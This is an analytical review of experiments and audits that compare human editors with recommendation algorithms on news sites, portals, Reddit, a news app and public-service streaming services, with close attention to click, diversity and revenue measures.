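*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), the final version of the study, appeared in *Management Science*. It also finds that the algorithm outperforms editors on average, though editors do relatively better when there is little personal data or preferences vary more. It calculates that the best combination of the two could raise clicks by up to 13%, although no group of visitors saw that combination. *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (Kizielewicz, 2023), a Carnegie Mellon University news release on the study, adds that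 experienced editors did better than less experienced ones.

The working paper also estimates how much advertising revenue the site loses by using editors. If the site automated the whole page and clicks across it rose by the same 3.75% (the unrounded figure for the 4% gain), it would earn about $18,270 more each month, while a data scientist would cost roughly $7,200. But the experiment measured the gain only in slot 4. By the same arithmetic, and assuming no effect on the rest of the page, automating that slot alone would bring in about $550 a month, which is a small incentive for a site with 120 million clicks a month to take the slot away from its editors.

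### Editors who already followed clicks

Claussen and colleagues conclude that the editor and the algorithm in the German experiment may not have had very different goals. Each category's share of the articles on the home page was highly correlated with its share of page views, and the site's editors and data scientists told them that the newsroom watched its audience figures closely. They concede that the experiment was therefore probably not a test of journalistic values against engagement.

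The public registry entry for the trial in Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019), *The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, describes an editors' page on which the placement of articles may change in response to user engagement. It lists clicks as the only primary outcome. The researchers registered the trial in June 2019, more than a year after the experiment ended, so the entry cannot show which of the other analyses they had planned in advance.

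The experiment shows that an algorithm with enough personal data gets more clicks than editors who are themselves partly after clicks. Editors who put a dull but important budget story in slot 4 would presumably lose by more. That loss would not count against them, because they would have been pursuing an aim that the experiment did not measure. Claussen and colleagues make the related point that if the editors did not care about clicks at all, the measured gain would be an upper bound on what the data contributed, because some of it would come from the difference in aims.

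The algorithm chose only from articles that editors had already put on the home page, so it could not promote anything they had rejected. The treatment was therefore a hybrid design, with three human-chosen slots above an editorial pool, and the control was a page of human-chosen slots. Claussen and colleagues note that an algorithm choosing from a wider set of articles might have performed differently.

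### A fifth of the ranking score at Aftenposten

Aftenposten, a Norwegian national newspaper, says it wants to strengthen democracy and freedom of speech through trustworthy journalism. Its editors place the first four articles on the front page by hand, and three or four more at varying positions further down. An algorithm fills the rest, up to 90% of the page. The editors decide which articles the algorithm may use, under rules such as a minimum number of opinion pieces, and they can override the rules on placement.

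Before the test, everyone saw the same ranking. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* gives the formula for an article's score:

0.50 × popularity + 0.25 × recency + 0.25 × click rate

Each part of the formula is scored from 0 to 100. Journalists give every article an initial news value when they publish it, which feeds into the recency score. The personalised version reduced the three weights to 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20, and gave the remaining 0.20 to the article's predicted relevance to the individual subscriber. This prediction came from collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar click histories have read.

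The change also weakened the editorial weight. The recency score, which carries the journalists' news value, now counted for a fifth less than before.

From 30 November 2023 to 2 January 2024, Aftenposten randomly split about 58,000 subscribers who read it on their phones between the two rankings. Unlike in the German test, each reader kept the same ranking throughout. Three of the study's six authors work for Schibsted, which owns Aftenposten. The results below cover only the articles that the algorithm placed. The Gini index in the last two lines is 0 when every section of the newspaper gets an equal share and approaches 1 when one section gets nearly everything.

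| Measure | Same ranking for all | 20% personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Articles seen per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Clicks per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Clicks per article seen | 52% | 60% |
| Time spent per click | 103 seconds | 105 seconds |
| Share of article read per click | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Different articles shown per day | 142 | 245 |
| Different articles clicked per day | 128 | 229 |
| Clicks that went to the most popular fifth of articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |
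| Gini index of articles seen, by section | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Gini index of clicks, by section | 0.552 | 0.542 |

The click rate rose by 14.6%, mostly because readers saw 12% fewer articles in the feed. The number of clicks rose by only about 1%. The paper interprets this as readers needing less effort to find something interesting. The share of clicks that readers abandoned almost at once stayed at 1.5%, which suggests that the personalised picks were not clickbait. But headlines also inform people, and readers who scroll less see fewer of them. The most active readers saw 19% fewer articles per day.

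The absolute figures in the table look odd, because subscribers saw only 22 automatically placed articles in a month and clicked on half of them, unlike most visitors to a news site. The analysis leaves out articles that nobody clicked, though the paper says this raises the click rate only slightly. The difference between the groups is safer to rely on than either group's figures.

The most important omission for human-chosen slots is that the test leaves out the hand-placed articles, so it cannot show whether the extra clicks on automated positions were new or were drawn from the editors' choices. When Google News tested the method that the German site later adopted, clicks on recommended items rose by 30%, but the click rate of the whole home page did not rise. The recommendations had apparently drawn clicks from other parts of the page, although people did visit the site 14% more often.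 A newspaper could likewise report a success for its algorithm while the stories its editors had chosen lost readers.

### Narrower readers in a wider group

At Aftenposten, personalisation spread reading over more articles and, slightly, over more sections, but in Germany it did the opposite. Claussen and colleagues used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. They squared the percentage of a reader's clicks that went to each broad category and added up the squares. A reader who clicks on only one category scores 10,000, and one who splits clicks evenly between politics and sport scores 5,000.

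The index for clicks on slot 4 was about 6% higher when the algorithm filled the slot. The average was around 7,500, the score of a reader with 85% of clicks in one category and 15% in another. A 6% rise would take that reader from 85% to about 88%. The effect was larger for frequent visitors and for readers whose interests were narrow before the experiment. These figures come from the 2021 working paper, and the published article's abstract does not mention diversity.

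The results are compatible because the German index describes each reader, while Aftenposten's Gini index describes a whole group of readers. For example, two readers who see the same ranking might each read eight political stories and two about sport. Personalisation might then give one of them ten political stories and the other ten about sport. The group's reading would go from an 80/20 split to an even one, so its Gini index would fall to zero, while each reader's concentration would rise from 6,800 to 10,000. Aftenposten's logs record who clicked on what, so they could be used to check whether something like this happened there, but the study reports diversity only for the groups.

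The baselines differ as well. The German algorithm replaced an editor's choice, whereas Aftenposten's personalised ranking replaced one based mostly on popularity and click rates. Such a ranking tends to keep showing everyone the stories that have already done well. Almost any change that gave different readers different lists would have increased the number of articles shown per day, and replacing a fifth of the score with random numbers would probably have done so. The improvement at Aftenposten is therefore stronger evidence that the old ranking was narrow than that the new one is broad, and it doesn't show whether editors would have offered a wider range.

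The algorithms also had different amounts of control. In Germany, the algorithm fully controlled one slot and filled it with whichever category the reader seemed most likely to click on. Since the index measures concentration by category, this design made some narrowing almost inevitable. At Aftenposten, personal relevance made up only a fifth of the score, so a popular or recent story could still reach readers who had never shown an interest in its subject.

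Two other studies confirm how much depends on the measure. One is *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020), an early study at the Dutch financial newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad by three employees of its publisher. They followed 115 readers for a month and compared the editors' top five articles with each reader's personalised top five, measuring how much the articles within each list differed from one another. The personalised lists were more varied by section, scoring 0.74 to the editors' 0.60. The editors' lists were more varied by author, 0.93 to 0.87, because the recommender relied heavily on which authors a reader had clicked on before. These scores don't measure variety from day to day, so a list with the same five sections every morning could still score highly.

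Lu and colleagues also found more varied reading, but they compared reading before and after the recommender was introduced, so other changes in the news could have contributed. They then ran a ten-day randomised test with about 1,100 readers, using a version that gave more weight to fresh articles. It steered people towards newer stories without making the recommendations less accurate. The test showed that a publisher can add an editorial value to a ranking, but both groups had a recommender.

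Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, in *Empowering Editors*, used a month of data from VG, another Norwegian newspaper, to compare subscriber-only articles that editors had placed on the front page with those that an algorithm had placed. The algorithm spread its choices much more evenly over the available articles, with a Gini index of 0.46 against 0.83 for the editors, but the mix of topics was nearly the same. A front page that shows everyone the same articles will always look concentrated when researchers count articles, even if those articles cover a wide range of subjects. The comparison was not randomised, and the algorithm could not pick anything the editors had already chosen.

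| Study | Compared with | Measure of diversity | Personalised choice was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claussen and colleagues | Editors' choice for slot 4 | One reader's clicks, by category | Narrower |
| *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* | Ranking by popularity, recency and click rate | A whole group's views and clicks, by section | Slightly wider |
| Lu and colleagues | Editors' top five | Differences within one list | Wider by section, narrower by author |
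| Klimashevskaia and colleagues | Editors' subscriber-only articles | How evenly articles and topics appeared | Wider by article, similar by topic |

Of the four studies, only the German one measures how narrowly individuals read under each version of a page in a randomised test, but its evidence does not fully support its conclusion that algorithms lead people down a "rabbit hole". The index covers only clicks on slot 4, which drew 3% of the site's total, so it reveals little about what else people read. Most people clicked on that slot very rarely. At the average rate, 50 visits would produce between one and two clicks, divided between the two versions. The main comparison uses about 330,000 readers, a small part of the site's audience.

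The evidence that narrowing grows over time is also indirect. Claussen and colleagues calculated one index per reader and version for the whole five months, then compared frequent visitors with infrequent ones. They did not track each reader's index from month to month. Frequent visitors gave the algorithm more data, so it could target their favourite categories more accurately, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody's tastes had changed.

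None of these measures quite matches a newspaper's stated goal. A more even spread over sections can come from more football as easily as from more politics. Something like this happened at Aftenposten, where the Gini index alone would have shown only an improvement. Politics was the ninth most-seen section under the shared ranking, but personalisation pushed it out of the top ten and brought football in. News about Oslo fell from third place to eighth. Not all of the shift was towards lighter material, as world and national news kept the first two places and the debate section rose from eighth to sixth.

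### The missing experiment

The tests were short for studying drift. The German one ran for about five months, Aftenposten's for 34 days and the randomised test in the Netherlands for ten days. Nearly all their measurements came from click and reading logs, and none of them tested what readers knew about public affairs at the end. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* acknowledges that measuring even the effect on cancelled subscriptions would need a much longer test, but Aftenposten put the personalised ranking into production anyway.

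A longer run would not be enough to show whether human-chosen slots guard against drift, because every version of every page kept those slots. German readers always saw the editors' first three stories, and Aftenposten's readers always saw the editors' first four. According to the Aftenposten paper, editorial rules preserve a shared reality among readers and avoid echo chambers. That may be right, but the test provides no evidence for it because both groups had the same rules.

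The designs would also have hidden slow changes. In the German test, the same person switched between versions from one visit to the next. A reader whose tastes had narrowed under the algorithm would have brought those tastes to the editors' page too, so a comparison of the two versions would have missed the change. Aftenposten avoided this by keeping each reader in one group. But its paper describes a single relevance model, retrained every three hours on subscribers' clicks from the previous 21 days. If those clicks came from both groups, each group's behaviour affected what the model learned.

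A test of the slots themselves would assign readers, for a year or more, to pages with or without the editors' top stories and give each group its own copy of the ranking model. A third group would see the editors' stories, but its model would not train on readers' responses to those stories. If the algorithm's part of the page stayed closer to the newspaper's goals only when the model trained on those responses, the slots would be protecting the feed by supplying data. If it also stayed closer in the third group, the more likely explanation would be that the stories had kept readers interested in subjects they would otherwise have dropped.

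## Experiments on how human selection affects readers, rankings and revenue

Neither the German nor the Norwegian test measured what readers learned. Researchers in Japan have tried to, using the front page of Yahoo! Japan. A large majority of the country's internet users visit the portal, and it has shown them all the same short list of news headlines, which editors choose.

Itō (2015) described in *ソーシャル時代の「ニュース」と格闘する* ("Grappling with 'news' in the social media age") how about 25 editors, some of them former newspaper and broadcast reporters, compiled the list around the clock, all year. From some 4,000 stories a day, they chose about 100 for the front page, which showed eight at a time, each under a 13-character headline. Yahoo! News was still using the list in late 2022 or later, when it described its work against misinformation in a document on the website of Japan's communications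 ministry. When false news was circulating, editors made a point of putting stories about it on the list. It is unclear whether the list still exists in 2026.

### Learning from headlines

Some political scientists expect more media choice to widen the gap in political knowledge, because people who prefer entertainment can avoid the news. A portal may counter this by showing a budget headline to someone who came for celebrity gossip. *The knowledge leveling effect of portal sites* (Kobayashi and Inamasu, 2015) looked for this effect in a survey of 838 people, who reported their own portal use, and in the browsing histories of 1,000 people. Both datasets suggested that even people who preferred entertainment gained political knowledge from portals. But frequent portal users may differ from other people in ways that also affect what they know.

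An earlier study shows in more detail what people learned from the list. Yahoo! JAPAN's 2013 press release, *「Yahoo!ニュース」は政治に関する知識の学習に効果的* ("Yahoo! News is effective for learning about politics"), describes a joint project with Kobayashi during the general election of December 2012. About 1,000 people answered surveys before and after the campaign. For seven stories that had been on the list, the company's logs showed how often each person opened the front page while the headline was up and whether they clicked on it.

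For two of the seven stories, people who had opened the page more often were more likely to answer a quiz question correctly, even if they never clicked. One was about what the politician Ichiro Ozawa would do if he lost his seat, and the other was about an apology from the head of Japan's main business federation to Shinzo Abe, then leader of the Liberal Democratic Party. Most people knew about a North Korean missile and a nuclear reactor, probably from television and newspapers, however often they had opened the page. Few knew about the Italian prime minister's resignation or a referendum in Egypt, and the company suspects those headlines were too far down the list.

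Yahoo! JAPAN points out that the two stories that worked also had an element of human drama, so an engagement ranking might well have promoted them too. The foreign stories, which probably needed an editor's help more, seem to have gained little from it.

The study also found that people with little interest in politics formed more opinions of the party leaders' characters if they often used the front page. It counted any move away from "don't know" or "neither" as learning, whether the new opinion was accurate or mistaken.

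*Inadvertent Learning on a Portal Site* (Kobayashi, Hoshino and Suzuki, 2017) reports a three-month experiment that varied the proportions of news and entertainment in a portal's headline section. When the section contained more news, people who sought entertainment learned from it, which narrowed the gap in knowledge between them and people who sought news. The entertainment seekers did not leave for other websites. A follow-up survey found that the effect lasted two months after the experiment and suggested that it had spilled over into new opportunities to learn.

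*Experimental social psychological study on political learning in a highly information-oriented society* (Kobayashi, 2015), a grant report, appears to describe the same experiment. Participants installed a browser add-on that showed them an imitation of the portal's front page, and the researchers varied how many hard-news headlines it contained. Participants who saw more of these headlines ended up knowing more about politics. The report doesn't give the size of the gain.

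The spillover is the finding most relevant to drift. Someone who has learned who the finance minister is can make more sense of the next story about taxes, and may be more willing to read it. If so, a human-chosen slot could help readers keep up with a subject that the rest of their feed neglects. But the experiment measured knowledge, which can increase without making people want to see more political news.

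The experiment also varied the headlines' topics rather than who chose them. An algorithm required to include the same number of political headlines would presumably have taught people as much. The case for editors therefore depends on them choosing such headlines when an engagement ranking would not.

Yahoo! Japan's popularity probably also helped. Its entertainment seekers stayed, whereas users in the simulation by Chee and colleagues left when the recommendations bored them. A small newspaper that filled its front page with politics could not count on its readers to stay.

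Guaranteed exposure doesn't teach people much if the content is poor. In another experiment in the same project, Kobayashi randomly assigned Twitter users to follow either two politicians or the same two plus Toru Hashimoto for about a month before the 2013 upper house election. Seeing Hashimoto's posts had no detectable effect on what people knew about the issues, although it made them like him more. Kobayashi suspects that Hashimoto posted less about policy as the vote approached.

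### From a pinned message to a ranking

In *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*, Matias (2023) tested how an algorithm responds when people add something to a page. The Japanese experiment could not show this because the researchers controlled the headlines. Matias ran his test on Reddit, where users post links, discuss them and vote them up or down. He worked with the volunteer moderators of r/worldnews, a forum with more than 14 million subscribers.

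The moderators listed news sites, such as the *Daily Mail*, the *New York Post* and *The Sun*, that readers often reported for inaccurate or sensational stories. When someone posted a link to one of these sites, software randomly assigned the discussion to one of three groups. The first group got a message, pinned above the other comments, that asked readers to look for further evidence and post links to it. The second group's message also suggested voting down low-quality articles. The third group got no message. The analysis covers 1,104 discussions from December 2016 to February 2017.

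Matias and the moderators worried that the plan would backfire. If the message led to more comments, the algorithm might treat them as a sign of popularity and show the article to more people. Matias registered a prediction that asking for fact-checks would raise the article's ranking.

Both messages made comments more likely to include a link to evidence. Discussions of these sites attracted 494 comments a day, and the fact-checking message would have led to about 27 more of them containing a link, or between five and six in every hundred. Matias did not check the quality of the links.

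The articles also received lower vote scores under both messages. Reddit's published ranking code ordered posts by age and by upvotes minus downvotes, so the lower scores should have moved the articles down the page. The company admitted that this code was incomplete and out of date.

To see whether it did, the software recorded the forum's top 300 posts every four minutes and followed 516 articles for seven hours each. On average, articles with the fact-checking message ranked as many as 25 places below those without a message, with the widest gap shortly after the first hour. Reddit's first page usually showed fewer than ten articles, so a drop that large could have hidden a story from most readers.

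The average could come from very different outcomes, though. On Matias's scale, the top article scored 300, the 300th scored 1, and any article outside the list scored 0. An average loss of 25 could mean that every article slipped 25 places, or that one in ten dropped out of the list from about 50th place while the rest didn't move.

The evidence for the fall in ranking is weaker than the evidence for the change in comments. Matias's preregistered test compared the highest position each article reached and found no clear effect (p = 0.088 for the fact-checking message). He argues that this test was imprecise because articles with messages were competing with each other in the same ranking. In the later analysis, he adjusts for how many such articles were present at each moment, which is sensible, but he made this correction after the planned test had failed to find an effect.

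Lower vote scores may not fully explain why the fact-checking message pushed articles down the rankings. The message that suggested downvoting also lowered vote scores, but it had no detectable effect on ranking. The sample may have been too small to show an effect, or the algorithm may have used something besides votes, such as the number of comments. Discussions averaged 12 comments with the fact-checking message, 22 with the message that suggested downvoting and 61 with neither. But the ranking could also have caused the difference in comments, since fewer people see an article that ranks lower.

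The experiment is still the most direct evidence here that a fixed human element can change what an algorithm does. It changed the position of the article that carried the message. When one article falls in a ranking, others rise, and some of those may have been stories without a message from the same distrusted sites. According to the published code, Reddit scored each post on its own votes, so demoting one *Daily Mail* story would not have affected the next day's.

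A recommender that retrains on its logs could spread the effect to similar items, for better or worse. On the Chinese video platform, clips that told people to go to sleep led to more late-night viewing. On Reddit, a message that the moderators feared would promote bad articles seems to have demoted them. In both cases, the people in charge could not predict how the algorithm would respond from the content of their intervention, so a publisher would need to test a new slot on its own system.

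Even a good experiment's results can quickly go out of date when a platform changes its algorithm. Reddit changed its ranking algorithm in the first days of Matias's experiment, and he left the data from before the change out of his analysis. He warns that the results cannot be used to predict what other algorithms would do.

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* describes a 24-day test on Blendle, a Dutch news platform, which added explanations to its recommendations. Readers did not open articles any more often. The researchers suspected that the explanations were not prominent enough. Reddit's message, by contrast, was the first comment that anyone saw.

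### Fewer clicks but higher sales

*The Effect of News Article Quality on Ad Consumption* (Iizuka, Seki and Kato, 2021) measured what human selection costs a publisher. The study used Gunosy, a popular Japanese news app that mixes advertisements into a personalised list of articles. Iizuka and Seki worked for the company.

Three members of Gunosy's content quality team checked whether articles were credible, objective, accurate and free of vulgar or violent material, and whether the headline matched the text. An article was labeled high-quality only if all three approved it, and low-quality if it contained words from a list of vulgar, violent or cruel terms. Over 30 days, this gave 537 high-quality articles and 4,472 low-quality ones.

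The company's logs showed that readers were more likely to click on low-quality articles but scrolled less far through them. Readers were also less likely to click on ads shown with these articles, or to buy or sign up for something after clicking (a conversion). These were only correlations, so Iizuka and colleagues ran a month-long A/B test, which they describe as "million-scale".

In the treatment group, the app inserted high-quality articles into the first three positions, while the control group saw the usual ranking. The treatment was close to having human-chosen slots at the top of an algorithmic feed, with the editors as a pool of approvers. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* summarises the test as restricting the personalised recommendations to high-quality articles, but the original paper clearly describes a change to the top three positions.

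On Android phones, the share of articles that readers clicked on fell by 4.1%. The click rate on advertisements rose by 3.2% and the conversion rate by 4.3%, so conversions per advertisement shown rose by about 7.6%. Sales per user rose by 5.6%. On iPhones, article clicks fell by 3.2%, sales per user rose by 3.6%, and both advertising rates also rose significantly.

Iizuka and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Sensational articles may compete with advertisements for attention, or good articles may make readers trust the app more. Competition for attention would explain the extra clicks on advertisements, but it less easily explains why people were more likely to buy after clicking. Trust explains that result better, though the test did not measure it. If competition for attention is the cause, the editors deserve less credit, because any article dull enough to leave the reader's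 attention free would have the same effect.

The effect on conversions was larger among people who had made more than a fifth of their recent clicks on social or economic news. Only advertisements for financial products had a statistically significant gain. This was useful to Gunosy, which had struggled to match the response that other Japanese news services got to such advertisements.

If Gunosy had judged the three positions only by article clicks, it would have seen a loss and had a reason to return them to the algorithm. Claussen and colleagues estimated what editors cost the German site by assuming that advertising income would rise in line with clicks. At Gunosy, clicks and advertising income moved in opposite directions, so that estimate could be wrong even about whether the editors cost the site money. However, the sites differ, and the German editors were already paying attention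 to clicks.

The staff costs may be manageable too. Gunosy changed the inserted articles at least once every five hours between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. At that minimum rate, three positions need about nine articles a day. The team had approved about 18 a day during the earlier log analysis. However, the reported sales figures don't subtract the experts' pay.

A month is too short to show whether 4% fewer clicks would eventually lead people to use the app less, or whether growing trust would bring them back more often. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of quality, because the inserted articles displaced the algorithm's personalised choices. According to the paper, the test used the articles from the log analysis, which is puzzling because that analysis covered a different period. If they were the same articles, some clicks may have been lost because the news was old.

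Gunosy's standard of quality was also very different from a public service remit. The experts chose from sport, entertainment and cooking as well as social and economic news, and an accurate recipe with an honest headline could pass. The result suggests that a human filter against clickbait can pay for itself, but it doesn't show whether choosing three stories about the city budget would also help the advertisement below them.

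## Content audits of what editors and algorithms promote

In the Japanese experiments, researchers or quality experts made sure the top of the page held political news or reliable articles. On most services, editors decide what goes there. Audits count the editors' choices, and a few compare them with an algorithm's choices on the same service.

### Entertainment on a German streaming service

*Let Me Entertain You* (de Zoeten, Hauck and colleagues, 2025) compares what editors and an algorithm recommended on one of Germany's largest public streaming services. German regulations require public broadcasters to offer education, information, culture, entertainment and advice. Using 2022 data, the researchers assigned each video to one of these categories. They left out children's programmes and also advice, which made up less than 1% of recommendations and clicks. The editors' recommendations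 were the same for every user, while the algorithm's were personalised.

| | Education | Information | Culture | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos in the catalogue | 24% | 42% | 16% | 18% |
| Running time of the catalogue | 27% | 22% | 20% | 31% |
| Editors' recommendations | 16% | 6% | 8% | 69% |
| Personalised recommendations | 43% | 3% | 6% | 47% |
| Clicks on editors' recommendations | 11% | 5% | 4% | 80% |
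| Clicks on personalised recommendations | 38% | under 1% | 8% | 54% |
| Clicks after a search | 9% | 6% | 18% | 66% |

The editors recommended entertainment much more often than the algorithm did, and the algorithm recommended far more education. Both gave information very little room.

The researchers had no data from the broadcaster on the editors' choices, so they reconstructed them from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, which had complete records for only 11 of the 15 days. The other four days can't explain the gap in entertainment recommendations. Even if the editors had recommended no entertainment on those days, their average would still have been about 51%, assuming a similar number of recommendations each day.

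A more serious problem is that the positions of the recommendations are uncertain. An item in the top banner, the most prominent area of the page, counts the same as one that few people scroll far enough to see. The researchers also received only a random half of the clicks, to protect privacy. This prevented them from following individual viewers but should have had little effect on the shares.

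De Zoeten and colleagues conclude that recommendations influence viewing more than viewers' own preferences do, because the clicks on each route roughly match what that route offered. But editors and algorithms both try to predict what people will watch, so the match could also mean that they predict well. Taste also seems to matter a lot, since two-thirds of the clicks after a search went to entertainment, although some people were probably looking for programmes they had seen advertised elsewhere. Culture did much better in searches than in either kind of recommendation, so some viewers apparently wanted more of it than the service recommended.

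The editors' entertainment picks drew at least 1.7 times as many clicks per recommendation as their other picks. Editors who follow audience figures would notice that, which may be one reason they favour popular programmes.

### The choice of baseline

The study calls recommendations unbiased if their mix of categories matches that of the catalogue. This is a questionable standard for a public broadcaster. Information makes up 42% of the catalogue's videos but only 22% of its running time, because news clips are short. Many also go out of date quickly, and few people would want old news clips to fill 42% of a streaming page.

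Counting recommendations makes sense because each position on a page holds one item, however long it is. But a public service remit is also about what people watch over an evening, and one film takes up as much of an evening as dozens of clips. The makeup of the catalogue also depends on what the broadcaster keeps online. If the broadcaster deleted half its information videos, the entertainment share of the catalogue would rise from 18% to about 23%, and the editors would look less biased even though their recommendations hadn't changed.

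Television schedules provide another baseline. De Zoeten and colleagues cite figures for Das Erste and ZDF, Germany's two main public channels, which devoted 57% and 54% of their programming to entertainment and about a third to information. The table below shows what share of the recommendations would have to switch category to match each baseline, calculated from their data. The television comparisons leave out culture because there were no figures for it.

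| Baseline | Editors | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue, by number of videos | 52% | 49% |
| Catalogue, by running time | 39% | 33% |
| Das Erste | 30% | 40% |
| ZDF | 30% | 37% |

The algorithm's recommendations are closer to the catalogue, though only slightly when counting videos, while the editors' are closer to television. None of these baselines is the remit. By every baseline, the editors recommended too much entertainment, and both the editors and the algorithm recommended too little information.

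### Whether more personalisation would help

De Zoeten and colleagues recommend testing a larger role for the algorithm, since this might reduce the bias towards entertainment. If the service replaced half of the editors' recommendations with personalised ones, and the algorithm's mix stayed the same, entertainment would fall from 69% to 58% of those recommendations. Education would rise from 16% to about 30%, and information would fall from 6% to under 5%.

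The change would therefore help education but not information, the category closest to the aim of keeping citizens informed. Even the gain in education is hard to judge, because the study counts documentaries as education, and a documentary can cover the causes of a war or a celebrity's divorce.

The algorithm's mix might not stay the same either. The study doesn't explain how the algorithm works or why it recommended so much education on a service where 72% of all clicks went to entertainment. If it learns from what people watch, some of its data comes from viewing that editors recommended, and removing their recommendations would change that data. It might also choose differently for the top of the page than for the positions it filled in 2022. The researchers rightly call for an experiment, which could settle this. But their data cast doubt on the assumption that editors always resist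 entertainment while algorithms promote it.

### The top banners of ten broadcasters

The German editors were typical. Bruun, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Publishing Public Service Media on Demand*, recorded the top banners of ten streaming services in six countries from 13 to 19 November 2023. They used new or neutral accounts, which should have minimised personalisation. Where the banner held only one or two programmes, they added the first row below it. They compared these programmes with what each company's main television channel showed between 6 and 11 p.m.

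The table combines some of their genres. Documentaries, lifestyle programmes and sport make up the rest.

| Streaming service and main channel | Fiction and entertainment: banner | Fiction and entertainment: channel | News and current affairs: banner | News and current affairs: channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC iPlayer, BBC1 (UK) | 77% | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| ITVX, ITV1 (UK) | 71% | 36% | 0% | 53% |
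| 4, Channel 4 (UK) | 60% | 53% | 8% | 12% |
| RaiPlay, Rai 1 (Italy) | 58% | 49% | 0% | 44% |
| CBC Gem, CBC (Canada) | 79% | 42% | 3% | 38% |
| TVP VOD, TVP1 (Poland) | 90% | 43% | 0% | 48% |
| VRT MAX, VRT1 (Belgium) | 88% | 28% | 2% | 45% |
| RTBF Auvio, La Une (Belgium) | 68% | 29% | 0% | 47% |
| DRTV, DR1 (Denmark) | 38% | 27% | 19% | 44% |
| TV 2 Play, TV 2 (Denmark) | 44% | 9% | 16% | 71% |

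Five of the ten banners had no news or current affairs. The counts somewhat exaggerate the contrast with television, because a five-minute weather forecast counts as much as a film. A programme also counts once for each day it stays in the banner. ITVX and 4 each filled 35 places with 14 different programmes, and a single programme made up most of 4's documentary count.

Bruun and colleagues think most of the companies are imitating Netflix to attract younger viewers. The Danish services are the exceptions, and the legal remit doesn't explain why. TV 2 Play was outside its company's public service remit in 2023, yet it promoted more news than iPlayer, which was inside the BBC's. A company with no news in its banner may still offer it elsewhere. TV 2, for example, has a news app and a 24-hour news channel, but someone who uses only the streaming service might never come across them.

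The editors did better at another public service task, supporting programmes made in their own country. Domestic programmes filled 91% of the places on both iPlayer and VRT MAX and 83% on TVP VOD. The share was below half only on ITVX and on RTBF Auvio, which relies on programmes from France and other French-speaking countries. Human-chosen slots can therefore serve one part of a remit well and another badly. PSM-AP, the research project behind the comparison, recommended in January 2025 that public broadcasters show a broader mix of genres at the top of the page.

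A one-week sample can't show whether the banners drifted towards fiction or had always favoured it.

### A viewer who follows the editors

The programmes editors put at the top may also affect what the algorithm shows later. In *Behind the Screen*, Benest, Birchall and colleagues (2025) tested this on four British services: BBC iPlayer, ITVX, Channel 4 and Channel 5. They looked at programmes about the arts, international issues, and religion and belief. The Media Act 2024 removed these genres from the public service remit, and the study's partners include charities that campaign for them. The researchers therefore judged the services by their own and the charities' view of what public broadcasters should promote, not by a legal requirement.

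The researchers set up four accounts on each service. They used three to watch only one of the genres each, and the fourth, a general account, to watch only what the service promoted most heavily, either in the top banner or in the first place in the first row. They watched two programmes a week on every account from February to April 2025. Software then recorded each homepage daily for six weeks in April and May, along with a "clean" version for a visitor who had not signed in. It ranked the programmes by prominence, based on their position and image size.

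On the clean homepages, the 100 most prominent programmes included 20 from the three genres on iPlayer, five on Channel 4, four on Channel 5 and none on ITVX. Benest and colleagues estimate that iPlayer gave this prominence to 3% of its programmes in these genres, which they describe as similar to the 2% on Channel 4 and Channel 5. But this comparison is unfair to iPlayer because its catalogue is larger. iPlayer had about 3,000 programmes, so 100 chosen at random would include about 3.3% of any genre, compared with about 4.5% on Channel 4 and 6.7% on Channel 5. By this measure, iPlayer's clean homepage represented the three genres almost in proportion to its catalogue, while the commercial services under-represented them.

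The general account on iPlayer had nine programmes from these genres in its top 100, compared with 20 on the clean homepage. It had none in its top ten, where the clean homepage had three to five. The accounts that watched only one of the genres were shown more such programmes than appeared on the clean homepage. On the other services, viewing habits made little difference.

Benest and colleagues regard the clean homepage as the editors' work, since the algorithm has no viewing history to use. If so, a viewer who followed the editors' suggestions exactly ended up with less of the arts, international issues and religion than the editors were offering. This is probably because most of the programmes the general account watched belonged to other genres, and the algorithm then recommended more programmes like them. Human-chosen slots can in theory protect a feed by giving the algorithm data about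 neglected subjects, but here they seem to have had the opposite effect because they gave it data about programmes that were already popular.

This is suggestive, but it comes from one account on one service. The study can't show how much the homepages of two general accounts would have differed by chance, or what would have happened if the account had watched more than two programmes a week.

Genre counts can also make a page look more serious than it is. Of the 40 international programmes that appeared prominently on iPlayer across all accounts, 27 were travelogues. ITVX had only two, *James Martin's Spanish Adventure* and *Ainsley's Mediterranean Cookbook*. An editor could meet a quota for international programmes with cookery shows.

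### Editors and an algorithm on Apple News

Editors performed better than an algorithm in an audit of Apple News, an app with more than 85 million monthly users in early 2019. In *Auditing News Curation Systems*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019) compared two sections of the app in the United States. Apple's editors chose five Top Stories from 100 to 200 pitches a day, while an algorithm chose up to six Trending Stories, displayed below them. A program operating a simulated iPhone collected the stories from 9 March to 9 May 2019.

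| | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories collected | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| New stories per day | 20.4 | 50.7 |
| Average time on display | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Different sources | 87 | 83 |
| Stories from the most common source | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Stories from the three most common sources | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Evenness of sources | 0.780 | 0.689 |

Evenness would be 1 if every source supplied the same number of stories. If p is the share of stories from a source and S is the number of sources, the formula is

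evenness = −Σ p ln(p) / ln(S)

Raising S to the power of the evenness gives the equivalent number of equally common sources, which is about 33 for the editors and about 21 for the algorithm. The two sections drew on a similar number of sources, but the algorithm relied much more on a few of them, especially CNN. The editors also used regional newspapers such as *The Miami Herald* when they were relevant to a story, while the algorithm picked no regional sources.

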